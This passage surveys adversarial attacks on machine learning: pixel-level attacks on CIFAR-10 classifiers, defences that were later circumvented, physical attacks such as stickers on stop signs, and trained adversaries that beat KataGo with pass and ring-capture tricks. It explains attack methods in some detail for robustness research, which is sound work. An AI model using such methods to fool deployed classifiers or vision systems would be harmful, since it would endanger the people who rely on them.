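A linear classifier that separates ships from trucks shows why such small steps are enough. It multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight and adds the products to get a score. It labels the image "ship" if the score is positive and "truck" otherwise. Suppose every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each value by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.031.

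Moving one value by 8/255 shifts the score by about 0.003. The attacker lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one, so every shift lowers the score. The total drop is 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6.

If a tester moves every value by the same amount but picks each direction at random, the shifts mostly cancel out. The typical size of the total grows with the square root of the number of values, so it is √3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 0.17. The chosen change shifts the total 55 times as far, although the two changes are the same size. This factor grows with the size of the image, and is 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values.

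The attacker can flip the label of a ship photograph with a score of 1 by changing each value by only one step of 1/255, which lowers the score by 1.2. The tester, making random changes eight times as large, would see the label flip about once in 220 million attempts. Random tests near an image therefore give almost no information about what an adversary will find there. K in the Lipschitz bound is about 307 for this classifier, so a score of 1 guarantees the label only for changes smaller than a single step.

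Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same contrast in training. They trained one network on digits with random noise of size ε added, and it still mislabelled 86.2% of adversarial examples. They then trained a similar network on a mixture of ordinary digits and digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, making new altered digits throughout training to suit the current network. It mislabelled 17.9% of adversarial examples. This was an early form of adversarial training, in which a system is trained on adversarial inputs so that it learns to handle them.

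### Iterated attacks and adversarial training

The gradient describes a deep network exactly only at the image where the attacker calculated it, so a larger change may carry the image into a region where the loss no longer rises in that direction. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) therefore studied projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that recalculates the gradient before each step, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD starts at a random point within ε of the original image and takes small gradient-sign steps. After each step, it moves any pixel value that is further than ε from its original back to the limit.

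Mądry and colleagues used the attack to define what a robust classifier is. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. They looked instead for parameters that make the average of the worst nearby loss small:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed changes δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and PGD solves it approximately. The outer minimum is the developer's problem. In practice the developer attacks each batch of training photographs, adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the attacked versions, and repeats this until training ends.

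For CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" allowed changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, the same limit as in the linear example. Its adversarially trained network labelled 87.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network after ordinary training. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a classifier labels correctly under a stated attack, was 45.8%. The paper called this significant but "still far from satisfactory".

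Robust accuracy, the share of images a network still classifies correctly under attack, depends heavily on the attack. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that a CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), and 45.8% against twenty steps. The paper's MNIST network fell from 93.2% to 89.3% when PGD used more steps and twenty starting points for each digit. Each figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack can lower it.

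Networks trained only against large one-step changes learned to handle the narrow range of images that the one-step attack produces, but showed no robustness against PGD. Anyone who had tested such a network only with the attack used in its training would have thought it secure.

Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. However, they had only sampled the possible starting points, and they acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss could exist.

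### Why adversarial examples exist

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of neural networks. Developers choose nearly linear designs because they are easier to train, and the ship-and-truck calculation applies approximately to such networks. As evidence, they moved an image of a digit steadily along the gradient-sign direction and tracked a network's ten scores. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and beyond a certain point the network misclassified the image over a wide range. This counted against a suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are scattered finely among ordinary images, like rational numbers among the reals.

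Near-linearity also explains why classifiers give confident answers to meaningless inputs, since a linear score grows without limit as the input moves away from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network 1,000 images of random noise. The network assigned some class a probability above one half for 93.4% of them, and classified about half of those as frogs.

Later measurements complicate this account. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents a method for finding exactly where a network switches from one linear formula to another along a line between two images. The tested networks used different formulas for a photograph and its adversarial copy, so they were not strictly linear near the photograph. They also switched formulas more often in the attack direction than in a random direction. These results are consistent with a weaker version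 of the account, in which a one-step attack works because the loss keeps rising overall, even though it bends often.

The near-linear account is fairly encouraging for testers. One gradient calculation per photograph can expose a failure that hundreds of millions of random changes would miss, so a useful test needs little compute. But the test works only to the extent that the network is close to linear. It can mislead testers, as it did with the networks that withstood one-step attacks but were fooled by PGD.

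Gilmer, Metz and colleagues proposed in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) that adversarial examples result from the geometry of the data. They studied an artificial task with a known right answer for every input. Each input is a list of 500 numbers that marks a point on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and the network has to classify which sphere the point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors with a version of PGD that stays on the surface of the sphere, so every point it visits is a valid input with the same correct answer. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

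On a high-dimensional sphere, a classifier can have a low error rate and still have an error close to most points, because almost the entire surface lies near the equator, whichever direction is called north. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a random point's height above or below the equator has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045. If a network fails on 1% of the sphere, the errors are furthest from other points when they form a single cap around the north pole. That cap has to reach down to a height of about 0.10 to cover 1% of the surface, so a typical point is only about 0.10 away from it. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly z/√n for any classifier, where n is the number of dimensions and the error rate equals the probability that a normal variable is more than z standard deviations above its mean. To double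 the distance from 0.10 to 0.21, developers would have to cut the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000.

In another experiment, the researchers could tell from a network's parameters whether it would make mistakes. The network's boundary is a stretched sphere with one coefficient for each of the 500 directions, and the network is perfect if every coefficient falls within a known range. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside this range, but the estimated error rate was still 10⁻¹¹ or lower because their effects cancelled out on typical points. The researchers also started the same network with coefficients that made it perfect, then trained it in the ordinary way. The average loss kept falling, but after 1,000 training steps the attack could find errors again.

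These spheres show that average-case and worst-case performance can diverge even when the task is perfectly specified, the inputs are legitimate, and the developer uses no trickery. On this task, testers can infer from any measurable error rate that most inputs have an error nearby.

It is less clear how far the geometry explains failures on photographs. The theorem does not rule out robust classifiers, even for spheres, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes one that is nearly perfect under attack. Gilmer and colleagues also found plenty of room for improvement on MNIST. An ordinary network misclassified 0.7% of the digits, and the nearest error was 1.3 away on average, but they could construct a set containing 1% of the digits that was 6.59 away on average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the sphere results as a warning about geometry that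 probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise because photographs contain many features that are useful but not robust. A feature is any number that can be computed from an image, such as a measure of how furry it looks. It is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an adversary has made the worst allowed change to the image. People don't notice the useful but non-robust features, but a network trained only for accuracy learns them because they improve its accuracy.

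"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) tests whether the alterations that fool a classifier contain information about the classes themselves. The researchers picked a new label at random for each CIFAR-10 training photograph, altered the photograph slightly until an ordinary network gave it that label, and stored it under the new label. A photograph labelled "cat" might therefore still look like a ship to a person. A new network trained only on this set correctly labelled 63.3% of unaltered test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also help identify the classes in ordinary photographs.

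A harder version of the experiment ruled out help from the visible objects. Ilyas and colleagues chose the new label by a fixed rule, so that every ship, for example, became a cat. A network that relied on visible shapes would learn to call ships cats and do worse than chance on normal photographs, but the new network scored 43.7%. The researchers also ran the reverse experiment, building training photographs that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these photographs produced a classifier with good accuracy both with and without an attack.

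This is strong evidence that such features exist and that networks use them, but it does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and mention adversarial examples, constructed by another researcher, from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of parameters. A network could have both kinds of weakness and also be nearly linear in a high-dimensional space.

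If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a classifier can score higher on a held-out test by using the same fragile features that make it easy to attack, because those features are present in the test photographs too. Nothing in the data marks them as illegitimate. The requirement that pictures which look the same to people be classified the same way comes from people, and the developers never wrote it down. Drexler noticed the same kind of missing specification in translation, and collecting more test photographs from the same source would not supply the requirement. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that networks trained without these features were harder to attack but classified natural images less accurately.

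### Defences that passed their authors' tests

Researchers have proposed many defences besides adversarial training, and usually reported good results against the attacks they tried. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were said to withstand attackers who know the network's parameters, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which means they disrupted the calculation that attackers use to find the network's failures but did not remove the failures. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

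*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways a defence can disrupt the gradients that PGD relies on. The defence may shatter the gradient, for example by rounding pixel values before the image reaches the network. Small changes to a value then usually have no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD makes no progress. The defence may also add randomness, so that each calculation gives a different direction, or process the image so many times that the gradient becomes vanishingly small or enormous.

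An attacker can get around defences that use rounding or randomness to obscure the gradient. When calculating the gradient, the attacker can replace rounding with a smooth function that closely resembles it. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a technique that Athalye and colleagues call expectation over transformation. Biggio and colleagues had met the underlying problem of uninformative gradients in 2013. In their experiments with PDF files, neural networks at first seemed much more robust than other classifiers, because their scores were so flat that the attack stopped after a few steps. Steering the search towards harmless-looking files allowed the attack to continue.

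An adaptive attack is designed or retrained against the particular defence it faces. After 2018, researchers proposing new defences were expected to try such attacks, and many did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen defences from three leading conferences, even though the developers of each had attempted an adaptive evaluation. No single strategy would have been enough for every defence. The paper concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each one has to suit the defence in question.

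Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate a range of strategies, not at random, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't mean that every published defence fails. The nine defences from 2018 are better evidence of how common the problem was, since they came from one conference and met a stated criterion. In both cases, competent researchers, testing in good faith and with full access to their own systems, missed failures that other people found within months or a few years.

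Researchers have tried to draw a checklist from these failures. Athalye and colleagues described five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack doing better than an iterated one. But *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that the checklist can mislead. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) counts adversarial training among the few defences that have kept any advantage under adaptive attack, but describes its performance as poor.

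### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

To make results comparable, researchers now usually test image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning. Most of the attacks follow gradients, but one makes random changes and keeps those that bring the image closer to being misclassified, so it does not need a usable gradient. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Because the set is fixed, it cannot replace the tailored attacks that Tramèr and colleagues recommend, and the accuracy it measures is still only an upper bound on a classifier's true accuracy under attack.

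With changes of up to 8/255, scores on CIFAR-10 have risen well above the 45.8% of 2017. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a leaderboard score of 70.69% for a 2023 network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% with a larger network and a large amount of synthetic training data. That network still ranked first on CIFAR-10 in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). An attacker who may change each value by up to 8 steps can therefore defeat one of the most robust classifiers available on about one photograph in four.

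Undefended classifiers can label unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs almost perfectly. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses one with 99.44% accuracy as its reference and finds that robust classifiers score between 82% and 94% on unaltered photographs. Part of that difference comes from the choice of network. When *VanillaBench* compares robust and undefended networks of the same design, the robust ones score between 4.8 and 7.8 percentage points lower. Developers who judged classifiers only by a held-out test of unaltered photographs would therefore reject the robust ones.

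People do better than the classifiers, but not perfectly. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people a small set of the altered photographs that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under this attack would be about 90%. In 32 by 32 pixel pictures, changes of 8 steps sometimes damage the object so much that the original label no longer fits, so some of the remaining errors should not count against the classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted, from how accuracy grew with computing power and data, that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that approaching that level with larger networks would be impractical.

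These figures all depend on the size of the allowed change. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), small networks trained with PGD scored 46.95% under AutoAttack at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, which is hardly better than guessing. The limit cannot grow indefinitely. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every value by more than half its range can turn any photograph into a plain grey square, which no classifier could label correctly.

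### Are tiny pixel changes a realistic threat?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object to the whole line of work. They argue that real attackers seldom need a picture indistinguishable from a particular original, and they could not find a convincing case in the literature where one did. Someone who wants a vehicle to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or hang a bag on it. Someone who uploads a forbidden picture can crop it, draw on it or choose another one. An attacker may not need to alter anything, and can look for a natural photograph that the classifier already gets wrong.

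This seems right as a criticism of how researchers choose threat models. A defence that works only against changes of up to 8/255 may protect nobody, because the attacker will use a change outside that limit. The argument gives much weaker support to the claim that narrow systems are testable. An attacker with more freedom can still do everything the restricted attacker can, so the classifier's worst case is at least as bad. Small changes are useful to researchers because, for most photographs, everyone agrees on the correct label after the change, so nobody can blame a failure on an ambiguous picture.

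Adversarial examples can also work outside a computer, even though photographing a printed image from a new angle or in different light changes its exact pixel values. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial photographs on paper and photographed the prints with a phone. A classifier still mislabelled many of the resulting photographs.

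In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used expectation over transformation to look for a pattern that fools a classifier on average over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions. They then 3D-printed a turtle with that pattern on its surface. People can easily see that it is a turtle, but a classifier trained on ordinary photographs labelled it "rifle" in 82 of 100 pictures taken from different viewpoints.

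Other researchers made visible changes that were meant not to arouse suspicion. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif and colleagues (2016) printed patterned spectacle frames that made face recognition systems mistake the wearer for someone else. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign. Drivers would probably have taken the stickers for vandalism and stopped, but the researchers' classifier classified it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car.

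These experiments were demonstrations by researchers who knew the classifier they were attacking, and don't show how often anyone attempts such attacks. A complete vehicle may also have maps, other sensors and many frames in which to correct a mistake. The stickers fool the classifier but leave the sign readable to human drivers, who would be likely to report a sign covered with a bag.

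## Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time, in almost every game. These opponents play Go so badly that beginners can beat them. When an attacker fools an image classifier, the failure can be blamed partly on the task, because nobody has defined exactly what counts as a ship and the attacker altered the picture. Neither explanation applies to Go, because the rules determine who has won and an adversary can only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

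### Capture, life and passing

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes its stones.

A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, usually because it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. A stone played into either eye would have no liberties, so the opponent can never fill both. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while its stones are still on the board. Much of the skill in Go is judging early which groups will live.

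A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then gets a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White gets an extra 6.5 points for moving second. Before counting, human players agree which stones are dead and remove them. The Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go skip this step and treat nearly every stone left on the board as alive.

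### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu published KataGo in 2019. Its neural network takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The policy assigns a probability to each possible next move, and the value estimates the chance of winning from that position.

KataGo can simply play a move from the policy, which is called playing without search. Normally it also runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step, or visit, starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet there. The network evaluates the new position, and the search adds it to the tree. On the way down, at each of KataGo's own turns, the search follows the move with the highest total of

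average value after the move + α × policy probability × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

where N is the number of positions the tree already holds from this point on, n is the number it holds after the move in question, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the policy rates highly and the search has hardly tried. At the opponent's turns the search follows the move that looks worst for KataGo. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the move that received the most.

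More visits make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that its strongest well-tested network of 2022 played like a weak professional without search, and that it played better than any person when it used more than 128 visits per move. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour, even on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo learned by playing about 57 million games against itself. Training adjusted its policy to match the moves its search rated highest, and its value estimate to predict the winner. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but KataGo's training games contained only the positions that two copies of it reach when they play each other. Facing an equally strong opponent throughout training therefore did not ensure that KataGo would be robust against other opponents.

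### Training an opponent for one program

Wang and colleagues adapted the training method of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. Their adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and it learns only from its own moves, because it needs to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. The threat model lets the adversary run KataGo's network on any position but not read its parameters. Anyone with a copy of a Go program has this much access.

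The adversary also searches before it moves, using 600 visits. In this search, it chooses its own moves by much the same formula as KataGo and uses KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's moves. It can therefore plan around the moves KataGo actually tends to play, including bad ones, whereas an ordinary search would assume a good reply. This model of KataGo is slightly wrong when KataGo searches too, but it takes little compute.

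The adversary's small network started with random parameters and needed about 1/48 as much computation per position as KataGo's. A random player loses every game to a professional-strength one, so it has few successes to learn from. The researchers therefore used a curriculum of KataGo versions that its developer had released from throughout training. The adversary first faced an early, weak version and moved on to the next whenever it won more than half its games. After it reached the strongest network, the researchers raised KataGo's number of visits in stages from 1 to 131,072.

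The most successful adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, where a GPU-day is one day of computing on an Nvidia V100 chip. That is just under 14% of the 15,881 GPU-days that Wang and colleagues give as a lower estimate for training KataGo. The adversary played about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's total.

### The pass attack

The first successful adversary was trained against a version of KataGo that did not use search. It secures one corner of the board and scatters stones over the rest, where KataGo is much stronger. Human players would agree that the scattered stones are dead. KataGo's network puts its chance of winning above 99.5%, and KataGo passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The scattered stones now count as alive, so the large empty areas around them border on both colours and earn KataGo nothing. The adversary's corner contains no KataGo stones,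 so it scores in full and the adversary wins.

This adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games after 20 GPU-days of training, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by 135 points on average, when KataGo was one move from losing by 86.

KataGo's pass lost these games under the rules Wang and colleagues had set it to use, though Go players may feel that it deserved to win. Its training had covered those rules, and the network receives them as part of its input. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents. An older KataGo network without search did even worse, losing every game to an opponent that placed stones at random and passed whenever passing would win.

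A little search removes most of this vulnerability. With 8 visits, KataGo lost 15% of its games to the pass adversary, but 88% when the adversary also simulated KataGo's search. With 32 visits, it stopped losing.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside territory that is provably its own. The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, but the patch introduced a new flaw. In a position called seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones, so both players should leave it alone. Because the patched KataGo may not pass, it plays into the seki once it has no other useful moves. Another adversary learned to set up such positions and beat the patched KataGo with them, though it lost to the original.

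### The cyclic attack

When the researchers repeated the training from a random start against the patched program, the adversary learned a different attack, in which it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring.

In a typical game, with KataGo playing Black at 1,600 visits, the adversary opens so poorly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90% before move 10. On move 20 the adversary starts building a small square group in one quarter of the board that would normally be judged dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a ring. From move 74 the adversary surrounds the ring from outside, over more than a hundred moves. Until move 189, KataGo could save the ring and win by a huge margin, with a move that a person who had played for a few months might find. Instead KataGo plays elsewhere and loses the ring, and nothing it does in the remaining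 109 moves can make up for the loss. In most games of this kind, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until shortly before the end, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

Without search, KataGo lost all 1,000 of its games against this adversary. At 4,096 visits, KataGo plays far above the level of the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games, and 95.7% of 1,052 against the patched version. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million. With so few games, the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

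More search helps, but slowly. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions, each the last from which KataGo could have won a game that it lost with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion. This is probably because the search uses the same network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search devotes few visits to moves that would save it. The adversary also adapted to more search. Its traps became inescapable an average of 8.4 moves before the capture against KataGo at ten million visits, compared with 6.4 moves against less search, so KataGo had to look further ahead to avoid them.

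The ring itself seems to disrupt the network's evaluation. Wang and colleagues took positions with a ring and broke it by changing the colour of a single stone. KataGo's evaluation changed greatly, even though the same groups were alive, the same player was ahead and the best move was the same.

Wu has said that such rings are normally very rare. This made them hard to find through ordinary use, like the tiny set of failing inputs in the earlier comparison of two systems that pass the same tests. Many amateurs and professionals had practised with KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either of its flaws. Cryptographers have shown how a dishonest developer could hide such a flaw in a network, but honest training produced one in KataGo.

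### Other programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues tried the cyclic adversary, without further training, on two other programs that play above human level. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat these programs. The adversary was also still predicting KataGo's replies, which often differed from the moves its opponent played. According to Wang and colleagues, another team used a similar training method at about the same time to beat a private replica of AlphaZero in 65% of games at 800 visits.

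People can carry out the attack more flexibly than the adversary program can. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, an online Go server. He then gave the bot a head start of three, five and finally nine stones, and won each time. With nine extra stones, a professional would beat practically any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

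An attacker can therefore develop an attack on a program they own and use it on one they cannot examine. Keeping the second program's parameters secret would give it little protection.

The adversary is a very weak player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it by 36.5 points as Black and by 65.5 as White. In a month of public play on KGS, it played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is beginner level. This test was a little unfair, because the adversary predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since the adversary also did badly against some other versions of KataGo.

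### Defences

In December 2022 KataGo's developer responded with a mild form of adversarial training. He hand-picked positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way and started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from them. The share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

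*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences. The team overlaps with the earlier one and used the same attack method. The first defence was training on hand-picked positions. The team tested KataGo's networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had at least twice as much of this training as the May 2023 network.

One new adversary beat the December network with a different method, the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones in a place where KataGo then needs to take one stone back. The superko rule forbids that recapture because it would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, so an adversary group that had been dead comes back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input marks every move the rule forbids. Even without the rule, KataGo would have gained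 nothing from the exchange. Another adversary found a new version of the cyclic attack.

KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to its training in February 2024. Against the network of May 2024, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary from May 2023 for another 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of what it took to train the May 2024 network. It learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits.

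For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the current adversary until it stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued this way for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It learned to beat every adversary it had trained against, though it seldom won every game. The last adversary, which it had not trained against, still defeated it with another ring.

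The team also trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo and most other strong programs use convolutional networks, which process the board starting from small neighbouring patches. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on large groups. At 32,768 visits, the transformer program played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, without having trained against the transformer program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

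The table gives the adversaries' win rates against each defended program, with the program's visits per move in brackets. The 0% for May 2023 comes from Wang and colleagues, and the other figures come from Tseng and colleagues. The last column compares the adversary's entire training with that of the program it attacks.

| Program under attack | Earlier attack, not adapted | Adapted or new attack | Adversary's compute |
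|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (32) | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, cyclic attack | 0% | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, gift attack | none known | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | under 5% (256) | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

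On the same accounting, the original adversary used 10% of the compute used to train the version of KataGo it attacked, instead of 14%, because Tseng and colleagues give a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute. The figure for the vision transformer is as high as 467% because the team had trained that program for only 563 GPU-days. Most of the adversary's training had already taken place against KataGo, and adapting it to the vision transformer took another 409 GPU-days.

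Every defence worked against the attack the defender already knew but failed against an adversary that could train against the defended program. Testing the May 2024 network only with known attacks would have shown a win rate of 3% or less for the attacker.

The vision transformer also narrows down the cause. If convolutional networks are not responsible, the most likely cause is self-play, which all these programs have in common. A program that only plays copies of itself, which assess positions the same way, may settle on a way of assessing groups that its games never test. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They mention another team's hybrid of the two designs, which is more robust on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

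### Why Go is a strong test

Go meets the first two premises of the argument for testing narrow systems about as well as any task could. It is a single bounded task, and the rules describe every input exactly. The adversary gives KataGo only legal positions and has at most 362 options per turn, including passing. By comparison, someone who may change each of the 3,072 values in a small photograph by up to 8 steps in either direction has up to 17³⁰⁷² options.

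Tseng and colleagues give further reasons to expect robustness in Go. The programs' average performance is far above human level, which is often not true of image classifiers or language models. Go is also adversarial by design, so programs that learn to play well already train against an opponent. Image classifiers seem to lose some ordinary accuracy when developers make them more robust. In principle, Go doesn't require this tradeoff, since a perfect player would also be impossible to exploit, but it seems to occur in practice. At 4,096 visits each, the KataGo network that went through nine rounds of adversarial training lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from.

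Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually fragile. The tested programs all learned in much the same way, through self-play in the style of AlphaZero. Programs for poker and Stratego use methods that aim more directly at a strategy nobody can exploit, and these might resist attack better. The results show that a program can have exploitable flaws despite an exactly specified task, superhuman average play and tens of millions of training games, but they don't show that every game-playing program has such flaws.

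### Is KataGo still superhuman?

The human victories started an argument over whether the word "superhuman" fits the strongest Go programs. "There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs", a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that it probably doesn't, because strong human players beat those programs.

Claims that a program is superhuman usually rest on Elo ratings, which place all players on a single scale. On such a scale, a player who usually beats a second player should also usually beat anyone the second player usually beats. But KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and a novice beats the adversary. No single scale can put these players in order, so we cannot use a high rating to predict how KataGo will do against an unfamiliar kind of opponent.

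Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call human-robust. A program fails it if an all-knowing observer could hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill, who doesn't know how the game would otherwise turn out, and that person would consistently and deliberately do much better. None of the tested Go programs meets this standard, because an amateur who took over before the ring was lost could defend it virtually every time by capturing the stones inside it.

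The older meaning is still useful for describing ordinary play. If a leading professional playing normal, strong Go needed a head start of a few stones to win half the games against KataGo, the size of that head start would roughly measure the gap between KataGo and the best human play. Pelrine's wins are almost no evidence of the size of that gap, because he used a trick that worked even when he gave the program a nine-stone head start.

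"Superhuman" therefore seems a fair description of how KataGo performs on average against people who are trying to play good Go. Without that qualification, the word is misleading, especially in an argument about safety, where readers may take it to mean that the program no longer makes mistakes a person would avoid.

### Will the flaws run out?

Optimists can point out that researchers keep finding the same few flaws. Nearly all the attacks that work against deep search involve rings, and people can learn to recognise a ring in minutes. Defending against a known attack also takes much less computing power than training the adversary. Over nine rounds of alternating training, KataGo's side took 282 GPU-days and the adversary's took 5,114. The attacks have become less successful at high visits since 2022, and one adversary beat the December 2023 network only by building almost the same shape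 inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues take this as a sign that training had shrunk the attack surface, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program completely. Wang and colleagues also think it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, attacking KataGo would take more computing power than anyone could obtain.

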